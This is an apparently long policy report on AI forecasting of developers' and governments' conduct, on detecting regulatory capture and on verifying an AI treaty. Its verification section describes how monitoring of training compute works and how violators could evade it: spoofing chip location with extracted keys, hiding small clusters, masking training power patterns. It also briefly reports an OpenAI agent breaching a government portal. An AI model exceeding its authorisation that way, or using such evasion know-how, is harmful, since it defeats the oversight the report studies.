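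The Financial Times tested an AI system on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market's forecasts, largely because it relied on them, and superforecasters beat both. These decisions are among the easiest government decisions to forecast, because the Federal Reserve makes them on a published schedule and many people are paid to predict them.

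A harder set of questions comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its Metaculus index covers events such as the government prosecuting a leading opponent. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts with those of three AI systems, from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. By August, 11 of the index's 37 events for 2025 and 2026 had happened.

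The AI systems helped most by finding events that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign while on active duty or soon after leaving it. The crowd gave this a 7% chance. Preseen gave it 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because both had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty. FutureSearch also found that GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a group linked to the president, had received a government contract worth more than $100 million. The crowd had put the chance of such an award at 13%. Metaculus resolved both questions as Yes.

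But on four other questions, one or both of these systems gave a high probability based on evidence that Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria. For example, Preseen gave a 98% probability that some state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%. On another question, the cases the systems cited showed that the criteria were faulty, and Metaculus cancelled the question. So the AI systems were clearly right on two of the seven questions where they pointed to existing evidence. That rate is high enough to be useful for finding leads that a person will check, but far too low to justify accusations.

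The AI systems and the crowd largely agree in their forecasts for 2027 and 2028, where the outcomes are not yet known. The correlation between the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast is 0.88. This is mildly reassuring, but they may agree because they rely on the same news, and both could be wrong in the same way.

The experts' forecasts provide a baseline for the AI systems. The political scientists' individual forecasts had an average squared error of 0.20, not much better than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. Taking the median of all the experts' forecasts and correcting for their pessimism cut the error to 0.10. Little's correction seems to have been fitted to the same 69 events, so that figure probably understates the error slightly.

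### Forecasting wars and coups

Statistical forecasts of state conduct are much older than language models. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, built a model that could distinguish countries heading for civil war or the collapse of democracy from stable ones with about 80% accuracy two years ahead. These crises begin in only a few countries each year, so most of the countries that such a model flags will remain stable. The problem is worse for coup models, because there are usually only a handful of attempts worldwide each year.

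VIEWS, a system developed by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. Countries at war this month are usually still at war next month, which makes much of the task easy. Predicting when fighting will break out or suddenly worsen is harder and more valuable.

Language models don't automatically solve this. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two models on whether conflicts would escalate. One, Meta's Llama, predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven under-covered countries, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, but fighting escalated in only about a quarter of those cases. In effect, the model treated the countries as "places where violence gets worse" instead of forecasting each case. Llama is not among the strongest models now, and the systems in the Metaculus tournaments do far more research. Still, an error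 like this would be easy to miss in an average across all countries.

### Does the skill carry over to secret decisions?

Good results on short, frequent questions might show a general skill that also works on rare decisions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the best reason to think so. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He argues that human forecasters often use judgment as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do, and that AI does have the time. For example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another.

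That result is impressive, but it depended on PDFs that the election board had published. When a few executives decide in private whether to release a model that failed a safety test, there may be no comparable documents to read. AI's advantage comes from analyzing such material, so without it the forecaster has to rely on base rates and judgment.

Base rates may also be missing, as with progress in AI itself. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it had solved one by November. A forecaster who is wrong about what models can do will probably also be wrong about what companies do with them.

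The tests also leave out secret decisions, because nobody can score a question until the answer is public. Sometimes the public answer is wrong. If a tournament in May 2026 had asked whether an OpenAI agent would break into a government computer system by the end of July, the organisers would have resolved the question as No in August, because OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal that June didn't become public until September. They would have rewarded the forecasters who had been most confident that no break-in would happen.

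Leakage can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Testing a system on past events is quick, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training, or its search may turn up articles written afterwards. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably make it reason as if it didn't know. In its own test, FutureSearch could not rule out that a newer model had an advantage simply because it knew more about the period just before the events, which helped it search better. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments largely avoid the problem by asking about future events, so their results deserve more weight than those of any backtest.

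Watchdogs often need answers to conditional questions, such as whether a company would change course if they filed a complaint. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems available about a year ago on such questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether the complaint would cause the change. Watchdogs tend to file complaints when the evidence is strong, and strong evidence may lead companies to change course even if no one complains.

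The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused, which they can't do with a real government such as California's.

Forethought proposes automated scenario planning for such questions. The user describes a situation and a possible action, such as the complaint. Language models then play the company, the regulator and the other actors, while another model acts as game master and judges what each move leads to. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments decided it. Forethought admits that validation is difficult, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and a bias in the game master would distort every run. Such a tool could show a watchdog possibilities it had overlooked, but the percentages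 it produces don't deserve much trust yet.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a watchdog's respected forecasting system announces an 80% chance that a company will miss its deadline for hiring an auditor. Journalists ask the company about it, and the company hurries to name a firm before the deadline. The forecast then gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though it may have been right when the system made it and the watchdog got the result it wanted. A watchdog that cared only about its score would therefore withhold the warnings most likely to prompt action.

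A forecast can also make the conduct it predicts more likely. Anthropic weakened its safety policy partly out of concern about its competitors, and a credible public forecast that every rival will soon drop a safety commitment could give each company a reason to drop it first.

To measure such effects, a watchdog could forecast whether companies will keep a large number of promises, publish a randomly chosen half of the forecasts, and keep the rest sealed with a date stamp. The sealed forecasts would show how accurate the system is, and comparing how often companies kept the two sets of promises would show the effect of publication. If publication raised the share of kept promises from 60% to 70%, the watchdog would need about 350 promises in each half to have a good chance of detecting the increase. AI developers may not make that many dated promises in several years, so the experiment would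 probably have to include other industries.

### A record that would settle it

Someone would have to build a track record from questions about the conduct of developers and governments, separate from questions about sport and share prices. Writing enough questions used to be the bottleneck. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves questions automatically. People would still have to check the answers, because two of the AI systems misread the criteria in Bright Line Watch's index.

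Evaluators should compare the AI systems with skilled human forecasters and with two simple baselines, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the base rate. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved as No, so a forecaster can get a respectable score just by doubting that anything will happen on time. A system's forecasts are useful to a watchdog only if they clearly beat that strategy.

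It takes many forecasts to judge how well a system predicts rare events. If it gives 100 possible events a 5% chance each, about five should happen. Nine or more might suggest that the forecasts were too low, but that would happen by luck about one time in sixteen even if every forecast were right. The organisers should also reopen old questions when a court case, an audit or a leak reveals what happened. Comparing the scores before and after those corrections would be the most direct test of how well forecasting skill carries over to decisions made in secret.

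Such a record is already under way for government conduct. Bright Line Watch has AI systems' forecasts for 38 questions about American democracy in 2027 and 2028, made before any of the events could occur. The last questions are due to be resolved at the end of 2028.

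## Detecting and predicting regulatory capture

It is much harder to establish that an industry has captured its regulator than to check whether a company has named an auditor, and people often claim capture on weak evidence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests.

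### What counts as capture

Their test has three parts. An investigator has to say what the public interest is, specifically enough for others to dispute it. The investigator then has to show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. Finally, the investigator needs evidence that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

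Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough to prove regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The police would want to talk to the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence alone.

A recent European case shows how hard the test is to meet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can serve as a standard for the public interest. Judged by the AI Act's original dates, the delay was a shift away from the public interest, but legislators also passed the amendment, so the standard itself has changed. As for industry action, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects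 key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reports campaigners' claim that the proposal echoed the companies' messages. It also reports that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million to €151 million in two years. This evidence doesn't show that the lobbying caused the delay, since officials might have postponed the duties anyway, for example because regulators weren't ready to enforce them.

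A regulator that adopts a company's proposal on its merits has not been captured. To distinguish this from capture, an investigator can check what the regulator planned before the company contacted it, and whether groups with opposing interests asked for the same thing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan included several provisions that AI companies had requested, but the administration already disliked regulation and might have written them anyway.

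Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Early theorists worried mainly about established companies using rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues report that most of the experts they interviewed feared corrosive capture for AI. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors.

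### How AI companies seek influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
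| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research or supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or choosing flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Using technical prestige or celebrity |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Swamping officials with material |

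These counts show which channels the experts noticed, not how much each one changed policy. The interviewers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The newcomers account for much of the growth. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous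 years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of these groups wanted to block state AI laws and punish the legislators who proposed them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

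Spending alone is not regulatory capture. Companies disagree about regulation, so total spending doesn't show which policies the money supports, and the spending may not succeed. By April 2026, efforts to stop states from regulating AI had "repeatedly failed", according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026).

Staff moves are harder to count than money. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), labelled 100 news articles and found ten high-profile moves between government and industry, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the official kept a stake in a company while in office. But six of the ten came from 25 articles that the researchers had chosen for being about capture, so the count is weak evidence of how common such moves are.

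### Matching industry drafts to laws

The most direct evidence of influence is a law that repeats a lobbyist's words. One simple way to find such copying is to split both texts into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and count how many they share. Suppose an industry draft says "Developers must report serious incidents to the office within thirty days of discovery." This clause has 13 words and therefore nine five-word sequences. If a bill copies it but changes "must" to "may", seven of the nine still match (78%), even though reporting is now optional. A bill that keeps the duty but words it as "A developer has thirty days to tell the office about any serious incident it discovers" shares no five-word sequences with the draft.

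Word matching can find copied text but can't show how much the copying matters. In 2013 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that amendments to the EU's proposed data protection law resembled papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. A website called LobbyPlag then put the lobbyists' papers and the amendments side by side. The Daily Dot reported 64 instances of identical text. Between 22% and 26% of the amendments from each of three British members of the European Parliament contained lobbyists' content, according to Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*.

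Those shares are striking, but members eventually proposed 3,133 amendments, according to Horten's *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments* (2013), and 64 is about 2% of that. The comparison is rough because LobbyPlag counted a month earlier and may have covered a different set of amendments.

The Independent reported that rivals replied that the privacy side copied too. A Green member answered that industry sent hundreds of submissions and campaigners far fewer. LobbyPlag's founder said that one German member had no idea where his wording came from, because members have so much to read. That would be influence, but it looks more like the result of overwork than of a deal. *EU privacy lobbying amendments* (Horten, 2013) says that counting the lobbying may be a starting point but is "a very long way from the ...".

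LobbyPlag had good evidence that lobbyists wrote some of the proposed amendments to the GDPR, but a copied amendment still has to pass a vote. One Chamber of Commerce memo had recommended lower fines, yet the regulation the EU adopted in 2016 allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, twice the maximum in the original proposal.

"Copy, Paste, Legislate", a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to find legislation copied from special interests, which often write "model" bills for legislators to introduce in many states. It compared known models with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress, using the equivalent of 150 computers running for months. It found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law. Even with the software, more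 than 30 reporters worked on the project for two years, according to a statement by USA Today's owner on Business Wire.

About 21% of the copied bills passed. Judging whether that is high would require comparing them with bills on the same subjects in the same states that were not copied from model legislation. Not every model bill is against the public interest, since think tanks and campaigners write them as well as companies.

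The investigation did reveal something missing from official records. Michael Squires, one of its reporters, said in National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022) that almost nobody documents the moment when a model bill changes hands. The Center for Public Integrity also built a tracker that lets reporters paste in a bill's language and see whether it has appeared in other states (National Press Foundation, *Tracking Copycat Bills*). A local reporter can use it to find out whom to ask about a bill.

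### Sorting comments and lobbying reports

Language models can match texts by meaning, so they can catch reworded clauses that word matching misses. American agencies are a good place to try this because they must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider those comments before finalizing the rules. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years. Their software split the rules into provisions and the comments into claims, then shortlisted pairs with similar meanings. A language model decided which of those pairs matched.

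When an agency added a provision to a final rule, it copied wording directly from 26% of the matched comments and paraphrased another 32%. For provisions it modified, the figures were 11% and 12%. In a proceeding where the agency had cited individual comments, the software recovered 88% of the known links. Its findings that an agency had adopted a commenter's wording were less reliable. People confirmed them in 80% of 70 blind checks, so one in five accusations of copying based on such findings would be doubtful.

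An agency may also adopt a comment because the comment was right. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) compared individual duties in the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed and final rules. The agency revised 69% of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed and 52% of the rest. Within any one set of rules, however, the difference was too uncertain to show that comments mattered. Most of the revised duties had attracted no comments, so those revisions had other causes, such as the agency's second thoughts or conversations that were not recorded as comments. Hand checks also showed that text similarity could not reliably distinguish changes of wording from changes of substance.

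*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 comments to federal agencies on AI policy. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. This pattern doesn't fit well with the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. Companies may prefer to make their case in meetings, which the study did not cover.

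Lobbying reports are shorter and easier to sort. In the United States they list the client, the total spent and the issues or bills discussed, and a language model can group thousands of them by subject. But filers don't have to disclose which side the client took or how much it spent on each bill. To learn a client's position, researchers need public statements, which *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) compiles by hand for the main AI developers. Its author has the impression that the companies oppose regulation even more in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies sound more supportive of regulation in public than in private. If so, even a model that classified every public statement correctly would make the industry look friendlier to regulation than it is.

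### Mapping jobs and money

Software can also map who has worked for whom and who has paid whom. It extracts these relationships from biographies, lobbying registrations, financial disclosures and the funding notes in research papers, and records each as a dated link, such as "worked for this senator until March". An investigator can then look up which of the officials who worked on a rule came from an affected company or left to join one.

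Such a map should find cases like that of Cédric O, which Wei and colleagues' experts cited. O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have covered it. His case was already famous, but less prominent people are harder to trace because names repeat and records are incomplete. Tran and colleagues used software to extract authors' affiliations from comments. About 76% of its answers were correct, and it found only 65% of the affiliations present.

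A link on the map is also weaker evidence of capture than it looks. Suppose that 30% of officials who favoured an industry later took jobs in it, compared with 25% of officials who didn't favour it. If there were initially a 10% chance that an official had favoured the industry, learning that the official later took a job there would raise that chance to only about 12%. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several industry-friendly decisions and later became a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in that case but not proved.

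### Can anyone predict capture?

People have tried to predict regulatory capture since at least 1892, when the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railways. Olney expected the new commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

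A modern version would need an outcome with a date. One candidate is whether the EU will postpone or weaken the AI Act's high-risk duties again before 2 December 2027. The warning signs should be things that outsiders can observe beforehand:

- a sharp rise in lobbying spending by the affected companies
- industry's share of officials' meetings (77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023, according to Wei and colleagues)
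- industry wording in official drafts
- moves between the responsible office and the companies
- missed deadlines for guidance or enforcement

Past cases would show how much weight to give each sign. Suppose legislators postpone one in ten such duties a second time, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a jump in lobbying has been three times as common before postponements as at other times, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. If industry wording in drafts has been twice as common, they rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. That last step assumes the two signs are independent, but companies that spend more on lobbying probably also send more drafts, so 40% would be too high.

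Forecasters could score this question like any other, but a Yes would show only that policy had shifted. Someone would still have to decide whether the shift was against the public interest and whether industry caused it. Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and competitiveness, and a delay could serve some of these while damaging others. Two members of Birhane and colleagues' team often disagreed when they independently labelled 100 articles for signs of capture. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team might have settled them differently. Using a language model to decide would introduce the model's own slant. Most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested sided most often with government and industry commenters and least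 often with labour unions.

Most AI laws are new, so there are also few cases to learn from. With so few, a useless sign can easily look predictive. If ten useless signs each have an independent 10% chance of fitting the past cases by luck, the chance that at least one fits is about 65%.

The most serious problem is influence that leaves no text. Agenda-setting, the channel experts named most often, works partly by keeping ideas from being considered. If a regulator drops a rule after a private dinner, before anyone has drafted it, there is no text to match. A model trained on known cases would learn to detect careless influence and could miss discreet influence. The open-information view is weakest here, since meeting notes and internal emails would help more than better analysis of published documents.

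A warning can be useful without proof. Carpenter and Moss are strict with scholars, but they accept that citizens and policymakers nearly always have to act on inconclusive evidence. A 25% risk is reason enough to request a list of meetings, invite comments from groups that have stayed silent, or ask the agency to explain a change, provided the burden of doing so is less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent. The same risk is not reason enough to call an official captured. Carpenter and Moss note that casual claims of capture often come with demands to abolish the regulation, so a watchdog that raises false alarms could help the industry it distrusts.

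### The cases a model would need

To find out whether capture is predictable, researchers would need a labelled set of perhaps 200 past decisions from AI and several other industries, such as finance, medicines and telecommunications. The set should include many cases where an industry lobbied hard and lost, because a model trained only on successes can't learn what distinguishes them from failures. Older decisions are especially valuable if courts or archives have since released the private records.

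Reviewers with different political views would label each part of Carpenter and Moss's test separately. Those judging whether policy moved away from the public interest should not know who lobbied for the change, and they should be able to answer "unclear". Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, perhaps the closest thing to a proven case of capture, but they have doubts even about that.

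The software would then use only information that was public before each decision. It would train on the earlier decisions and predict the later ones, and its accuracy would be compared with that of a simple rule based on lobbying spending alone. If it beat that rule even in cases where the crucial influence became public only years later, its early warnings would deserve weight. If it did better only where lobbyists' wording remained in the draft, it would be useful mainly for detecting copied text. If the reviewers couldn't agree on the labels, forecasters should predict only changes in policy and let investigators with access to the records judge whether "capture" had occurred.

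## Verifying a treaty on AI development

A treaty on AI could set its limits in numbers, which could leave less room for argument about violations than there is about whether an industry has captured its regulator. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do it safely. They accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

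The draft treaty limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also prohibits keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These rules complement each other. One H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 11,700 days to do 10²⁴ operations, so 16 would need two years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 28 hours.

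The draft sets a low limit on training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft allows. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten list three looser drafts, one that bans training above 10²⁵ operations and two that ban it above 10²⁷. Reaching 10²⁷ would take the hidden site more than three years instead of 28 hours, so the difficulty of verifying a treaty depends heavily on the limit its negotiators choose.

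### Three jobs for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to the first job.

The first two jobs each have a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut off. If inspectors lose track of new chips, governments can halt production, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the specialised memory.

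Inspectors can't fall back on switching off hidden chips, because they can't switch off a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on compute falls. Satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, even when nobody is hiding them. The world probably has no more than about 1,300 data centres above that size, few enough for inspectors to visit, but it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

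Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is trying to hide it. Sales records put a rough ceiling on hidden capacity, but it is too high to be reassuring, because the records leave roughly a million chips without a known owner.

A treaty that limits computation to block a particular ability will probably have to lower the limit over time, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation as algorithms improve.

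Koopmanschap and Barten may be too confident about the first two jobs, because they set aside legal and political obstacles. Inspectors can cut a site's power only if the host government lets them. But a government that refuses at a declared site at least reveals that it isn't complying.

A hidden site can also help a violator even if it is too small for a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who develops forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then uses them in a larger run at a monitored site. Inspectors could catch the larger run by checking training at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods, but they would miss it if that run were also secret.

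### Tracking the chips

The second job requires tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre, which nobody yet does. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

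Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, about ways to check where exported chips are. Feldgoise and his colleagues assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation using "pings" met all four criteria.

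In a ping-based check, trusted servers measure how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. Signals move through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, it would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A slow response is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion also causes delays.

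The chip has to prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. For example, a device in Singapore could use the key to pose as the chip while the chip itself was in Shenzhen.

Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement. After a failed ping, the authorities know that a chip may be missing, but someone still has to go and look for it.

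The US Congress may soon require location checks for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the proposed Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the act might be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. Negotiators expected to release the final text of that bill in December.

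The act's wording could undermine it even if the technology works. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could accept "periodic" inspections instead of pings. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors rely on surprise for the same reason.

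The act covers only exported chips, whereas a treaty would also have to cover those that American companies keep at home. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and identity marks that are hard to fake. Chips already in use would be harder to include, because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they had been.

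### Six layers of checks

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out how they are being used. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would confidentially declare how they had used their chips. Inspectors would then check that the declared work happened and obeyed the rules, and that no other large-scale work had taken place. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, and they think each, if fully developed, could give meaningful evidence of compliance without the others.

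| Layer | What it could catch alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Skilled attackers may break them |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Data traffic that the declared work can't explain | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns of declared work | False declarations and large amounts of undeclared work | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
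| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and will report | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Violations that staff reveal by accident or through inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations at declared or hidden sites, without the host's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but today's features are not reliable enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

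Separate recording devices avoid some of this problem because inspectors don't have to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The inspectors would keep only the fingerprints. The method would not cover undeclared data centres, which would have no recorders.

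The layers that rely on people work best when many people know about the project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it, compared with 18% for a team of 20. The real chances would probably be lower, because a government would choose people for a secret project partly for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken these layers further.

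The layers can protect one another. A government that wanted to tamper with the chips' security features would need engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal it. Because the technical layers still need years of research, Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and teams of experts to try to defeat each method.

### Detecting training from a site's power use

One sensor method uses a meter on a data centre's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether such a meter could reveal a hidden training run. The inspectors would own the meter and would not need access to the chips or the operator's software.

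During training, the whole site's power use rises and falls roughly once a second because the chips work in step. They all calculate for a fraction of a second, which uses a lot of power. Power use then drops by about 30% while they exchange results before the next round.

Power use also rises and falls during inference (running a finished model for its users), but not at one steady frequency. Requests arrive at random times and vary in length, and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones.

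The rhythm of training also varies, because every round has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network connection can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that is used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves to follow a drifting signal.

Their detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power pulses at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that frame. It then looks for the path through the frames that stays on strong pulses with the fewest changes of frequency:

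Score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Strength here is the logarithm of the ratio of a pulse to the frame's typical level. During training, a path can follow the rhythm as it drifts and so score high. During inference, the strongest frequency jumps around, and these jumps lower the score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

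In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second.

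A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period is too high for continuous monitoring, because an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive periods and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. When they simulated 2,000 innocent sites for a day each, three set off an alarm, which is consistent with that target.

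They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, most of which barely affected the detector. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. It also made training less efficient, so an equally good model needed 93% more compute, which would extend a 30-day run to about 58 days on the same chips. Another method needed 267% more compute, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours.

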